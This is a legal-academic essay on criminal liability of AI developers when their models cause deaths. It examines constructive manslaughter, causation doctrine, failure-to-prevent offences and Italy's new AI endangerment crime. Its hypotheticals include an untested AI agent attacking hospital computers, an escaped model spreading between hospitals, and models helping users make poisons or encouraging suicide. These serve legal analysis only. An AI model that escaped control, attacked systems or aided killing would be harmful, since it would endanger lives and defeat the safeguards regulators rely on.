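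In *Minding the Gap in Unlawful and Dangerous Act Manslaughter* (2008), Barry Mitchell agrees that someone who kills with one punch has crossed a moral threshold by committing an assault. But the death may have been unforeseeable, and he thinks the gap between what the attacker could foresee and what happened is too great for a manslaughter conviction. Ashworth (2008), in *A change of normative position*, is also unconvinced by this justification and by the limits its supporters sometimes attach to it.

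Horder's argument is a good reason to deny an attacker the excuse of pure accident, but Mitchell is right that it doesn't establish how much extra liability he has taken on. Without some further limit, a shoplifter whose victim dies of shock would be guilty of manslaughter. The argument is most persuasive when the deliberate wrong already carried the kind of danger that caused the death.

### Whether the argument covers a paperwork breach

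An argument developed around assaults does not always fit a breach of an AI safety rule. Horder was writing about people who deliberately wrong someone, and a company that misses a filing deadline by mistake has not done that. Gardner's version fails here too, because if the breach is a strict-liability offence, there may be no guilty mind to carry over to the death. Even *Reform of Offences against the Person*, a later defence of "moderate" constructive liability, considers whether the accused's decision to use violence can justify such liability, and nobody at an AI company has made that decision.

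*R v Hughes* (2013) shows what can happen when a legislature bases liability for a death on a paperwork breach. Hughes was driving without insurance and with only a provisional licence, which he said he had thought was a full one. According to the UK Supreme Court, neither offence required fault or carried a prison sentence. But a car on the wrong side of the road hit his vehicle head-on, and the other driver died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing a death by driving while uninsured and without a full licence, which could have sent him to prison. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, notes that Hughes had been driving safely and could not have avoided the collision.

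The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that a driver "causes" a death for this purpose only if some fault in the way he controls the car contributes more than minimally to it. Simester objects to building a moral requirement into the word "cause", since physical causation does not depend on blame. The practical answer for a drafter is to state the fault requirement expressly in the offence, so that judges don't have to find it in a word that most people understand differently.

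*R v Taylor* (2016) concerned a death after someone took a vehicle without the owner's consent. The UK Supreme Court required fault in the driving itself, even though such a taking is usually a deliberate wrong, to which Horder's argument might seem to apply. It said the accused's driving explained why the vehicle was at the scene but did not cause the accident. It also thought strict liability more natural in a regulatory offence than in a serious crime that exposes people to much longer sentences.

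Suppose a developer deliberately files its annual risk summary a week late to avoid bad press, and one of its models kills someone during that week. The company chose to break the rule, but not to expose anyone to much danger. Mitchell's gap is therefore at least as wide here as in the single-punch case, even though the breach was deliberate.

Skipping the safeguard test is different because the rule plainly exists to guard against the risk that an untested model may attack computers that people's lives depend on. The chief executive may never have thought of hospital patients, but he knowingly removed a protection for people like them. In this respect Horder's argument fits him better than it fits the man who throws one punch, because the rule he broke was meant to prevent such deaths. Knowingly hiding a continuing danger from a regulator belongs in the same category.

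Ashworth could answer that legislatures sometimes require precautions against tiny risks, so breaking a safety rule is weak evidence of how dangerous the conduct was. That is a fair reason to require some fault about the danger as well as the breach, but it does not seem to justify abandoning the offence.

Many of the defendants will be companies, which may also matter. Horder (2014), in *Bureaucratic 'Criminal' Law*, defends regulatory crimes partly on the ground that companies cannot suffer emotionally and lack the dignity and autonomy that limit how the state may treat people. He still thinks the law must treat companies fairly and proportionately. His argument supports a lower fault requirement for the company than for its executives. It does not support convicting the company that the laboratory deceived, because convicting companies regardless of how careful they were gives them little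 extra reason to be careful.

### Constitutional limits

In some countries the constitution limits how little fault a legislature can require. Canada's Supreme Court held in *R v Vaillancourt* (1987) that certain crimes, including murder, carry such serious stigma or penalties that the constitution requires fault reflecting the nature of the crime. In *R v Martineau* (1990), the accused said he had expected only a break-in, but his companion shot two people dead. The court struck down a rule that made such deaths murder without proof that the accused foresaw death. *Creighton* set a lower minimum for manslaughter. A Canadian legislature could therefore create an AI manslaughter offence based on a foreseeable risk of injury, but it could not call the same offence murder.

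Canadian legislatures also cannot make imprisonment a penalty for absolute liability offences, which allow no defence of reasonable care. That would rule out a prison sentence for an executive whose company a laboratory had deceived, whatever the offence was called.

Under the Italian constitution, criminal responsibility is personal. In decision 364/1988, the Constitutional Court interpreted this to mean that a person is criminally responsible only if they were at least negligent about the most important elements of the crime. It also held that unavoidable ignorance of the criminal law is an excuse, for example when the text is hopelessly obscure or courts interpret it chaotically. A developer could invoke this excuse if prosecutors relied on an ambiguous safety framework. A developer that had asked the regulator what a clause meant and followed the answer would have a particularly strong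 case.

Italy's Court of Cassation applied the principle to unintended deaths in its 2009 *Ronci* ruling. The Italian penal code punishes people whose intentional crimes lead to a death they did not want, and the case concerned the supply of drugs to someone who died from taking them. The court held that the prosecution had to prove both the drug offence and negligence as to the death, which required that a reasonable person in the supplier's position could have foreseen and avoided it. Supplying drugs to someone obviously drunk or ill might be negligent, for example.

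In *Ronci*, breaking drug law did not in itself amount to negligence, because that law does not set rules for supplying drugs safely. A duty to test a safeguard is a rule about taking care, so an Italian prosecutor would find it easier to begin showing negligence by a developer who breached it. But the prosecutor should still expect to have to prove that the particular company could have foreseen a death from the particular release.

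England has no equivalent constitutional rule. The decisions in *Hughes* and *Taylor* interpreted particular statutes, and Parliament could in principle reverse them with clear enough words. A drafter would still do well to follow the Italian rule, because it limits the offence to the cases where Horder's argument is strongest.

The offence could require the prosecution to prove a knowing breach of one of the shortlisted duties, together with a risk of death or serious injury that a reasonable developer would have foreseen. "Knowing" should mean that the company knew it had not run the required test, and either knew of the rule or was plainly indifferent to it. Otherwise a company could protect itself by never reading its own framework. The shortlist contains only duties meant to prevent deaths, so the risk will usually be easy to prove. But an executive who skipped a worthless test would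 face only the penalty for the breach. A company that failed to notice the test had not been run would also escape this offence, which is a real drawback, though prosecutors could still charge it with gross negligence or corporate manslaughter in a bad enough case.

### Slabe's alternative

Slabe would model the offence on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, rather than base it on a breach. Under that section, prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable in all the circumstances.

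In the AI version, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system, even if only internally. It would not have to show that the AI knew or intended anything. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He puts the burden on the company because it has the evidence.

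Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, although he has some sympathy for strict liability in claims for damages. The US Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and it presumes that serious crimes require fault. Convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction should express. Slabe also worries that strict liability could deter useful work. Transporting nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so society loses little if strict liability discourages some of it, but the benefits of AI are not limited to one purpose.

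His American precedents offer limited support for a severe offence. In *United States v Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, while allowing a defence for officers who are powerless to prevent a violation. Park's fine was $250. The case supports liability for failing to prevent a violation, but gives little support for a conviction comparable to manslaughter.

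If no law had required the safeguard test before the hospital attack, a prosecution for constructive manslaughter would fail for lack of an underlying breach. Slabe's offence could still apply, and the company would have to explain why releasing the model untested was reasonable. This is a considerable advantage while the most useful control duties are not yet law. Prosecutors would also not have to fit an AI agent's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime, as section 199 requires them to do with an employee's fraud.

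Slabe's proposal would leave companies uncertain about what the law requires. Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about", but developers don't yet agree on which precautions are reasonable, and a company would learn the answer only at its trial. It could be convicted despite having obeyed every existing rule, or acquitted despite having broken its own framework if its other precautions were good enough. Under constructive manslaughter based on a precise duty, a company would know before release what it had to do.

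The reversed burden is easier to defend for an offence of failing to prevent harm than for one called manslaughter. In *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a legislature to require a company accused of misleading advertising to prove its diligence, largely because the offence was regulatory. A court might well accept the same burden for a company whose AI system has caused serious harm, particularly if the penalty is a fine. It would have more reason to hesitate if a company could be convicted of homicide because it failed to prove it had taken care.

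## Proving that the breach caused the death

In the hospital example, the breach was assumed to have caused the death, but at a real trial the company would dispute this. It might argue that the test would have missed the flaw, or that the agent would have got into the hospital's network some other way. Prosecutors would have to prove what would have happened if the company had obeyed the law, which nobody can observe.

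But-for causation requires that the patient would have lived without the breach. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes a causal link as a minimum condition of liability for damages everywhere, with each legal system adding its own limits. Criminal courts require much stronger proof of that link than civil courts do. An English jury must be sure that the death would not have happened without the breach, and an American jury must find this beyond reasonable doubt.

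Proving that the breach caused the death requires comparing the unlawful release with a lawful one. The release was a but-for cause of the death, since there would have been no attack without the model. But this doesn't show that the breach was one, because the patient might also have died if the company had run the test, passed it and released the same model a week later.

### Why a higher risk is not proof

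Suppose experts could agree on two figures. When developers run the test, 2 per cent of releases lead to a fatal attack, and when they skip it, 5 per cent do. Among 100 companies that skip the test, five will have a fatal attack, but two of those would have had one anyway. The probability of causation is the chance that a harm which occurred was due to the breach and not to the risk that existed anyway:

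(risk with the breach − risk with compliance) ÷ risk with the breach = (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 60 per cent

A 60% chance that the breach caused the death would satisfy most civil courts, which require only that causation be more likely than not. In a case published by the National Archives, a doctor failed to refer Doreen Marshall to hospital, and she died the next morning of an untreated pulmonary embolism. The trial judge agreed with her husband that she would probably have survived if she had been referred promptly. Italian law goes further and presumes causation in some civil claims. A criminal court, however, must presume innocence, and if it convicted companies on a 60% chance, two in every five would not have caused the death.

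Only the ratio between the two risks matters, as the table shows.

| The breach multiplies the risk by | Probability of causation | Risk with the breach, if compliance leaves 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 20 | 95% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | Impossible, because it would exceed 100% |

Courts do not define being sure as a percentage. If 95 per cent were enough, the breach would have to multiply the risk by twenty, from 2 per cent of tested releases ending in a fatal attack to 40 per cent of untested ones. In other words, the missing safeguard would have to remove 95 per cent of the danger. A safeguard that halves the danger is well worth having, but statistics alone could never prove that its absence killed anyone. Proof is even harder when developers rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, because each removes only part of the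 risk.

The formula also assumes that the two groups of releases differ only in the test. Companies that skip tests are probably careless in other ways, which may explain some of the extra attacks. The formula further assumes that the breach never prevents a death. If it sometimes does, fewer than two of the five attacks would have happened anyway, and 60 per cent is too low. The figure is also too low if the breach made some deaths happen sooner, because the formula counts those deaths as background risk, whereas homicide law treats shortening a life as killing.

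Most importantly, the formula assumes that the court knows nothing else about the case. If the hospital's records show that the agent got in by the exact technique the test looks for, the probability that the breach mattered is well above 60 per cent. If the agent used a stolen password that no test would have caught, the probability is close to zero.

Nobody yet has figures for how dangerous an AI safety breach is. Researchers can estimate the danger of speeding because they have records of a great many collisions at known speeds, but there is no comparable record of fatal AI incidents, let alone of similar models released with and without a particular safeguard. Developers also replace their models so often that figures for one may be of little use for judging the next. Safety tests can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but not how often someone then dies.

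Investigators of an AI disaster, unlike those of a factory accident, can rerun the event. They can switch the safeguard on, repeat the request that preceded the death and see whether the model refuses. However, as Just Security points out, these models may respond differently to the same input. The investigators would therefore get a rate, such as 90 refusals in 100 attempts. A figure of 90 per cent has already proved too low to sustain an English manslaughter conviction.

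### A 90 per cent chance of survival

In September 2017 Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, a hallucinogenic drug at a music festival in Dorset. She became seriously ill in nearby woodland. He stayed with her for hours, filming her and exchanging messages with her family, but he did not take her to the medical tent about 400 metres away, even after her mother told him to. He asked a friend to send medics, but they went to the wrong place. She died that night, and a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter.

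In *R v Broughton* (2020), only one expert gave evidence on causation, according to Storey (2021) in *Causing Death by Failing to Seek Medical Help*. He put the victim's chance of survival at 90 per cent if she had received medical help by ten past nine. She died without help and would have had a 10 per cent chance of dying with it, so the formula also gives a 90 per cent probability of causation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because there was still a "realistic possibility" that she would have died anyway. Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, quotes the court's comparison with an operation that carries a 10 per cent risk of death, where the patient and the doctors could call the chances very good but could not be sure that the patient would survive.

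The timing also made causation harder to prove. Broughton had to get help once there was a serious and obvious risk of death. His lawyers argued that the jury could not be sure such a risk existed before ten past nine, and after that her chances of survival were falling. A developer that fails to give California's 24-hour warning could exploit the same difficulty. On the first day it may be unclear that an escaped model threatens anyone's life, and by the third, when the threat is clear, a warning may be too late to help.

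Storey thinks the court asked the wrong question. The question in *R v Morby* (1882), the case on which the court relied, was whether the neglect had shortened the victim's life, not whether treatment would have saved it. That distinction would help the prosecution where treatment would certainly have given someone another day or two, but it helps less where treatment might have achieved nothing, because a jury can't be sure that the neglect shortened the life either. Storey's stronger complaint is a practical one, that the court's test encourages defence lawyers to think up reasons why the treatment might have failed. Lawyers for an AI company could easily do the same with a safeguard.

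Before *Broughton*, English courts were more willing to leave such evidence to the jury. *Causation in homicide* (Rasiah, 2024) describes *R v Misra* (2004), in which two junior doctors failed to treat a patient's infection. An expert first said the patient had a very high chance of survival with proper treatment, then accepted under cross-examination that he was not sure, and finally said he was as certain as one could be about treatment at noon on the Saturday. The Court of Appeal held that causation was entirely for the jury to decide. In *Dawson*, the petrol-station case, the court approved telling jurors that they could be sure of something that a scientist could not establish with scientific certainty.

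These cases put an expert witness who gives precise figures at a disadvantage. An expert who says that treatment would very probably have worked may leave the jury free to convict, but one who says "90 per cent" has told the court how much doubt remains. AI engineers normally report their results as percentages. Guidance for expert witnesses, which Rasiah helped to draft, says that experts should describe their own degree of certainty and let the court relate it to the standard of proof. That is sensible, but a jury will find it hard to ignore ten failures in a hundred attempts once it has heard about them.

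### Contribution and blame

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a death with several causes. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died after a binge in which he took heroin bought from Marcus Burrage, along with oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law required at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. The experts said that heroin contributed to Banka's death and that he would have been much less likely to die without it, but they could not say whether he would have lived. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received 20 years.

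The Supreme Court reversed that part of the conviction. It held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and nobody had proved that Banka would have lived without the heroin. Justice Scalia compared this to baseball, where a first-inning home run is a but-for cause of a 1–0 win but not of a 5–2 win. He also doubted that a looser test could work, asking whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50 per cent more likely, or 15, or 5. Burrage was still guilty of supplying the heroin, which carried a sentence of up to 20 years. An AI statute with a separate offence for the breach would similarly let prosecutors convict a developer of the breach when they could not prove that it caused the death.

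The court noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead, and that five states had adopted modified tests for deaths with several causes. Under such a test, known as material contribution, prosecutors must show that the breach played a more than trivial part in the death, but need not show that the victim would otherwise have lived.

Material contribution suits a death like Banka's because the heroin was undoubtedly in his body and acting on his breathing. It would also suit an attack in which two flaws in a model each gave an agent part of the access it needed. It does not help when it is unclear whether the breach played any part. For example, if a company skips a test that might have found nothing, the omission contributed to the risk of death but may not have contributed to the death itself.

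A breach can also fail the legal test for causation when the accused's conduct was clearly a but-for cause of the death. In *R v Hughes* (2013), the case of the uninsured driver whom another car hit head-on, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the collision would not have happened without Hughes's driving, but his driving had only put him in the place where the other car hit him. The judges gave the example of a woman who asks a neighbour to collect her husband from the station. If the husband dies in a crash on the way home, her request was a but-for cause of his death, but nobody would say that she killed him. The court therefore required fault in the driving itself.

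The court also said that Parliament must use unambiguous words to displace the ordinary approach to causation, because calling someone a criminal killer is so grave. It could have done so for uninsured drivers by referring to any driver whose vehicle "was involved in" a fatal collision. An AI statute could likewise apply to any fatal incident involving a non-compliant model. That offence would be easy to prove, but a company that had missed a filing deadline would be guilty if its model happened to be running on a computer involved in a death.

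### Two judgments on Flight 447

French courts have reached opposite conclusions about the causes of the same air crash. Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The crew reacted wrongly, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Air France crews had already reported similar problems with the probes in 2008 and 2009. The courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France had caused the deaths by failing to prepare the pilots.

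A French criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge listed four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. These were not enough to convict under French criminal law because "no certain causal link" with the accident could be proven (quoted in DW's *France*, 2023).

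On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary homicide and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). According to the court's list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), Airbus had not programmed the cockpit display to explain the failure in its first seconds, had not introduced its stall-recovery procedure before the accident, had underestimated the seriousness of the failure, and had been slow to inform the airlines. Air France had not trained its crews properly for this situation and had not made good use of their earlier reports. The court found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to creating the situation that made the deaths possible.

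The trial court looked for certainty about the link between the negligence and the accident, whereas the appeal court's formula requires certainty that the negligence contributed to a dangerous situation. Being certain that untrained pilots face more danger is much easier than being certain that trained ones would have survived. The appeal court also addressed the harder question, finding that the right message or procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly. It relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and it rejected the argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

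An English court applying *Broughton* would have asked whether anyone could be sure that these pilots, at night and with their instruments failing, would have followed the procedure correctly. It is hard to see how the answer could be yes. Airbus (2026) said that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case, and announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation. The convictions came 17 years after the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). A bare requirement to prove "cause" in an AI offence could produce the same delay and disagreement.

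### Replacing proof with increased risk

Claus Roxin, a German criminal lawyer, proposed in 1962 that a breach should be enough for liability if it increased the risk of death. A few years earlier, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered the case of a lorry driver who overtook a cyclist too closely. The cyclist was drunk, swerved and died under the wheels, which might well have happened even if the driver had left the proper distance. The court did not hold the driver responsible for the death because his breach might have made no difference. Roxin argued that the law tolerates only the risk that remains when drivers keep their distance, so a driver whose breach made the death more likely should answer for it.

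The main objection to Roxin's rule is that it turns an offence of causing harm into an offence of creating danger, with the death deciding only who gets prosecuted. Critics add that it denies the accused the benefit of the doubt about causation. If a breach raises the risk of a fatal disaster from 2 per cent to 5, only three of every five companies convicted under the rule caused the death. If it raises the risk from 2 per cent to 2.1, about 95 per cent of the convicted companies would have had the same disaster even if they had obeyed the law.

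Roxin's supporters can reply that the driver did run the cyclist over, so the physical cause of death is certain and the only question is whether to attribute the death to the driver's wrong. That reply is fair for lorry drivers but less convincing for a developer whose missing safeguard would have worked on only some users, because the missing safeguard may have had no physical connection to the death.

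English law came close to Roxin's rule in the case of James Wilson. Wilson was uninsured, had been smoking cannabis and was driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone when he hit and killed Charlie Heywood, who had stepped into the road without looking properly. Expert evidence put the risk of death at 31 per cent at 40 miles per hour and 7 per cent at 30. Given that Heywood died when hit at 40, the probability that he would have survived being hit at 30 was therefore (31 − 7) ÷ 31, or about 77 per cent. The Court of Appeal upheld Wilson's conviction for causing death while uninsured. In the passages that Rasiah quotes, the judges held that it was enough that the driving significantly or materially increased the risk of death. Otherwise, they said, even a driver doing 100 miles per hour could avoid conviction by pointing to the 7 per cent risk of death at 30.

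The courts upheld Wilson's conviction on a figure of 77 per cent but quashed Broughton's on a figure of 90 per cent. Rasiah suggests that the difference may lie in the purpose of the driving statute in Wilson's case, which carries a maximum of two years in prison. Another argument for Wilson's guilt appears in *Regina v James Samuel Wilson* (2019), the Court of Appeal's decision on his sentence. The judges reasoned that at the legal speed his car would not have reached the crossing until Heywood was safely over. The judges who upheld his conviction had declined to reason this way because it was close to "metaphysics".

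When several deaths follow one breach, a jury could be almost sure that the breach killed someone without being able to say whom. Suppose a company leaves a safeguard off a chatbot, and four users separately die in ways the safeguard was meant to prevent. If each death has a 60 per cent probability of being due to the breach, the chance that none of them was is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or less than 3 per cent. This calculation works only if the four cases are independent. If a hidden defect would have made the safeguard useless, for example, it would have saved nobody, however many users died. Homicide charges also normally name a victim, but a statute could create an offence of causing at least one of several deaths. A widely used AI model is one of the few products for which such an offence might be useful.

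Italy and the British self-driving law use, in different ways, a test of whether the harm is of the kind the rule guards against. This test would have made *Hughes* much simpler, because compulsory insurance exists to compensate injured people, not to prevent collisions. The Flight 447 case would have met the test, since the warnings and training concerned exactly the kind of failure that preceded the crash. But the test doesn't establish whether compliance would have changed anything. If a company skipped a useless safety evaluation for cyberattacks and a fatal cyberattack followed, the case would meet the test even though the evaluation would not have prevented the death.

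For breaches of control duties, a manslaughter conviction should still require but-for causation. Prosecutors can sometimes prove it from a model's records, particularly if the missing safeguard would have blocked a specific action every time, such as cutting off a test system's internet access. Under Roxin's rule, courts would convict too many companies of deaths they did not cause. If a legislature wants to punish the increase in risk, it can create a separate offence with a penalty that reflects the expected harm.

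### When a user chooses to kill

Even if a safeguard would certainly have stopped a murderer, the developer can argue that the murderer caused the death. English law generally supports this argument. In *Kennedy*, the heroin case, the House of Lords adopted the principle that a person is not responsible for someone else's free, deliberate and informed act. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Hughes* that Kennedy had not caused the heroin to be administered, which was the only unlawful act alleged against him, because the buyer chose to inject himself.

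The principle does not cover every human act between the breach and the death. In *A, Regina v* (2020), a lorry driver fell asleep and hit a parked car, killing a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could still convict the person whose dangerous driving had left the car there, even if the jury was not sure that this precise event was foreseeable. A nurse who carelessly follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose would probably not break the chain of causation either.

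Some deliberate acts are not free enough to break the chain of causation. Berlinah Wallace threw acid over Mark van Dongen, whose injuries were so terrible that he chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge thought his decision and the doctors' acts had broken the chain between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018 and left causation to a jury, because there was nothing truly voluntary about his situation. Rasiah quotes the criminal lawyer Stark, who thinks the court was wrong and that the doctor's act was free, deliberate and informed. If the court was right, a developer whose chatbot had encouraged a suicidal user to die could not always argue that the user's choice broke the chain.

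However, a user who plans a murder and asks an AI model for help is acting freely, so under *Kennedy* the developer would not be treated as having caused the death. This would defeat the purpose of many AI safety duties. A safeguard against helping people to make nerve agents exists only because some people might freely choose to make them. If their choice always breaks the chain of causation, leaving out the safeguard can never count as causing a death.

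The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in the Empress Car case of 1998. A company kept diesel in a tank whose tap had no lock. An unidentified person opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann said that the answer to a causation question depends on why someone is asking. The police would say that a thief caused the loss of a stolen car radio, but the owner's wife might blame the owner for leaving it in the car. If a law requires people to guard against the acts of strangers, a stranger's act is an excuse only if it was extraordinary rather than an ordinary fact of life.

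In *Kennedy*, the Lords limited this reasoning to the strict-liability pollution offence in which it arose and refused to apply it to manslaughter. Their caution is understandable, since a pollution fine does not carry the stigma of killing someone. But Lord Hoffmann's argument depends on the purpose of the duty, not on strict liability, and a duty to block malicious users has the same purpose whether the penalty is a fine or prison. Requiring a knowing breach, as proposed, also removes much of the unfairness, because the company would have known that it was leaving out a protection against people like the killer.

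A statute should therefore provide that a user's deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if the safeguard was meant to prevent acts of that kind. After *Hughes*, the statute would have to say this expressly. *Kennedy* should still apply to other acts, such as when a company omits a safeguard against cyberattacks and a user asks the model for directions to a man's house and then bludgeons him.

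AI agents raise this problem less often, because an agent that attacks a hospital on its own initiative is not a person making a free choice. If a user told the agent to attack, the developer can again dispute causation under *Kennedy*.

### When another model would have helped

A developer may also argue that its breach made no difference because the killer could have got the same help elsewhere. Suppose two companies both leave out a required safeguard. A user asks the first company's model how to make a poison, follows the answer and kills someone. The first company shows that the second company's model would have given him the same instructions. If he would have asked that model instead, the first company's breach was not a but-for cause. If he had started with the second company's model, that company could have made the same argument about the first, so each company's breach would excuse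 the other's.

American courts have relaxed the but-for test for some deaths with more than one sufficient cause. In *Burrage*, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a victim whom one attacker stabs and another shoots at the same moment. Each wound alone would have been fatal, and a court will generally hold either attacker liable. But both attackers wounded the victim, whereas the second AI model did nothing. A well-known American textbook on tort law proposed a broader rule, under which each person's conduct is a cause if their combined conduct is a but-for cause and the test would excuse each of them separately. According to the textbook, no judicial opinion had approved this rule by 1984, and the court in *Burrage* declined to adopt, for drug deaths, what it considered the same rule.

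A legislature would have to resolve this itself. The fairest solution is to ignore any help that another company would have given only by breaking the law. The court would compare what happened with what would have happened if every developer had the required safeguards, so neither company could defend itself by arguing that the other would have given the same help.

Help from lawful sources is different. If the same instructions are in an ordinary chemistry textbook, or an older model that anyone may lawfully download provides them without refusing, the safeguard might have made no difference. The company should be allowed to argue this, which also fits the existing exclusion for publicly available information. But it should first have to produce some evidence that this user would have found and used the alternative. Many people give up when a model refuses, and others make mistakes when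 they have to piece instructions together alone. Records of the user's searches might show whether he would have succeeded. Even if he would have found the answer a month later, the breach shortened the victim's life by a month, which would be enough under *Morby*.

### When nobody might have acted on the report

A report can prevent a death only if its recipient acts on it, which is why prosecutors do not have to prove under Britain's self-driving law that an honest report would have saved the cyclist. The Paris appeal court faced the same difficulty with one of Airbus's faults. Airbus had rated the probe failure as "major" instead of "dangerous". According to the court, this prevented Europe's aviation safety agency from ordering changes to procedures and training, and ruled out grounding the aircraft, which the higher rating would have allowed. In its list of faults, the court treated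 the lost opportunity as a certain contribution to the danger, without finding that the agency would actually have grounded the aircraft.

The Law Commission's draft criminal code of 1989, which Rasiah discusses as an alternative, would have gone further. A person with a duty to act would cause a result by failing to do something that "might prevent" it. This would make it easy to prosecute companies for failing to report, but a company that omitted a report with a 1 per cent chance of saving someone would be guilty of causing a death that was 99 per cent likely to happen anyway.

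A court could instead ask what a competent official with the usual powers would have done. A company could then not avoid liability just because the office that should have received its report was slow or badly run. This test works if the official would clearly have had to act, but it is unfair if no official had the power to act, as with California's office. A competent official may also have several reasonable choices, and the jury would have to guess whether the official would have ordered an immediate shutdown or asked the company for more information.

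The 24-hour warning is easier to connect to a death because fewer people have to act on it. In the example of the escaped model spreading between hospitals, suppose six hospitals hear about the danger from another source and disconnect their systems within an hour. A seventh hears nothing, and a patient dies there two days later. Prosecutors could use the six hospitals' response as evidence that the seventh would have disconnected too if warned, and a jury might well be sure of it. It would be wrong to ignore such evidence merely because the statute also lets prosecutors rely on the match between the hidden danger and the death.

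It won't exist in most reporting cases, and prosecutors will need the matching rule. The British law's defence should then also be open to a company that can show that nobody who received the report could lawfully have acted on it.

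## Punishing the danger without waiting for a death

Causation is hard to prove largely because prosecutors must connect the company's breach to one particular death. An endangerment offence removes that requirement, which makes it the main alternative to a death-based offence. If releasing an untested model puts hospital patients in danger, the crime is complete on the day of the release, and the court does not have to decide whether testing the model would have saved a patient who died.

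Some endangerment offences require a concrete danger, so the prosecution must prove that the conduct put people at real risk in the circumstances of the case. Others are based on abstract danger, which means the legislature has already decided that the conduct is dangerous and the prosecution need only prove that the accused did it. For example, a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if he drives well on an empty road.

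A single statute can combine the two. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to recklessly do something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. The prosecution normally has to prove recklessness and danger, but the Code presumes both if someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he believed it was unloaded. This presumption would have applied to Lamb, who pointed a revolver at his best friend as a joke and killed him, even before he pulled the trigger.

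An abstract-danger offence for AI developers would make it a crime to release a model without running a required test. A concrete-danger offence would also require proof that the release endangered someone. Italy now has an endangerment offence written for AI, and it requires concrete danger.

### How Italy wrote its offence

In September 2025 the Italian Parliament passed Law 132, a general law on AI, and left the government to write the new crimes. Under Article 24, these were to include intentional or negligent offences based on a failure to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems, where the failure created a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the State.

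Under the Italian constitution, Parliament can delegate lawmaking to the government only if it sets guiding principles and criteria. Picotti (2025), in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, objected that article 24 set no clear ones for the new safety offences. Maiello (2025) also had doubts about how the government might draft the offences, and asked whether heavy use of AI in hospitals would lead to a new phase of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatments to protect themselves from prosecution.

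Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 adds article 437-bis to Italy's Criminal Code. It took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The government had sent its draft to Parliament on 24 June with an explanatory report, which appears in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), and the cabinet approved the final version on 4 August.

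The new article punishes anyone who fails to adopt the technical safety measures or human oversight required for a high-risk AI system, if this endangers people's lives or safety or the security of the State. It covers designing, training, producing, marketing and professionally using such systems (Rinaldini 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale*), and therefore most of a system's life. Unlike English manslaughter, it targets failures to act. A separate paragraph punishes people who tamper with a high-risk system and thereby create the same dangers. The government's explanatory report describes this as a closing provision, meant for outsiders who manipulate a system that its maker had properly protected.

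The failure itself must create the danger. If a company omits a required safeguard but three others would have stopped any harm, it has probably not committed this crime, although it may have broken EU law. Italian courts usually ask whether harm was a realistic prospect at the time of the conduct, so it is not a defence that nobody was hurt.

The basic offence requires intent. In Italian law, intent generally has to cover every element of a crime, and here the danger is one of them. The chief executive in the earlier example knew that his company had skipped the safeguard test but sincerely thought the model was safe. He intended the omission but probably not the danger, so he would not be guilty of the intentional offence. He would be guilty under the less demanding test of knowing breach.

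However, the offence also has a negligent form, which might cover him. The June draft made the same omissions punishable when they resulted from gross negligence, and Michelin (2026), in *Sull’AI l’Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech*, reports that liability for gross negligence remained, in certain circumstances, in the version approved in August. Rinaldini traces this threshold to a 2017 law on doctors' liability. That law is a sensible model because doctors and AI engineers both make difficult technical decisions under uncertainty, and a criminal court shouldn't punish every mistake. A company deceived by a laboratory's forged results would not be guilty under either form.

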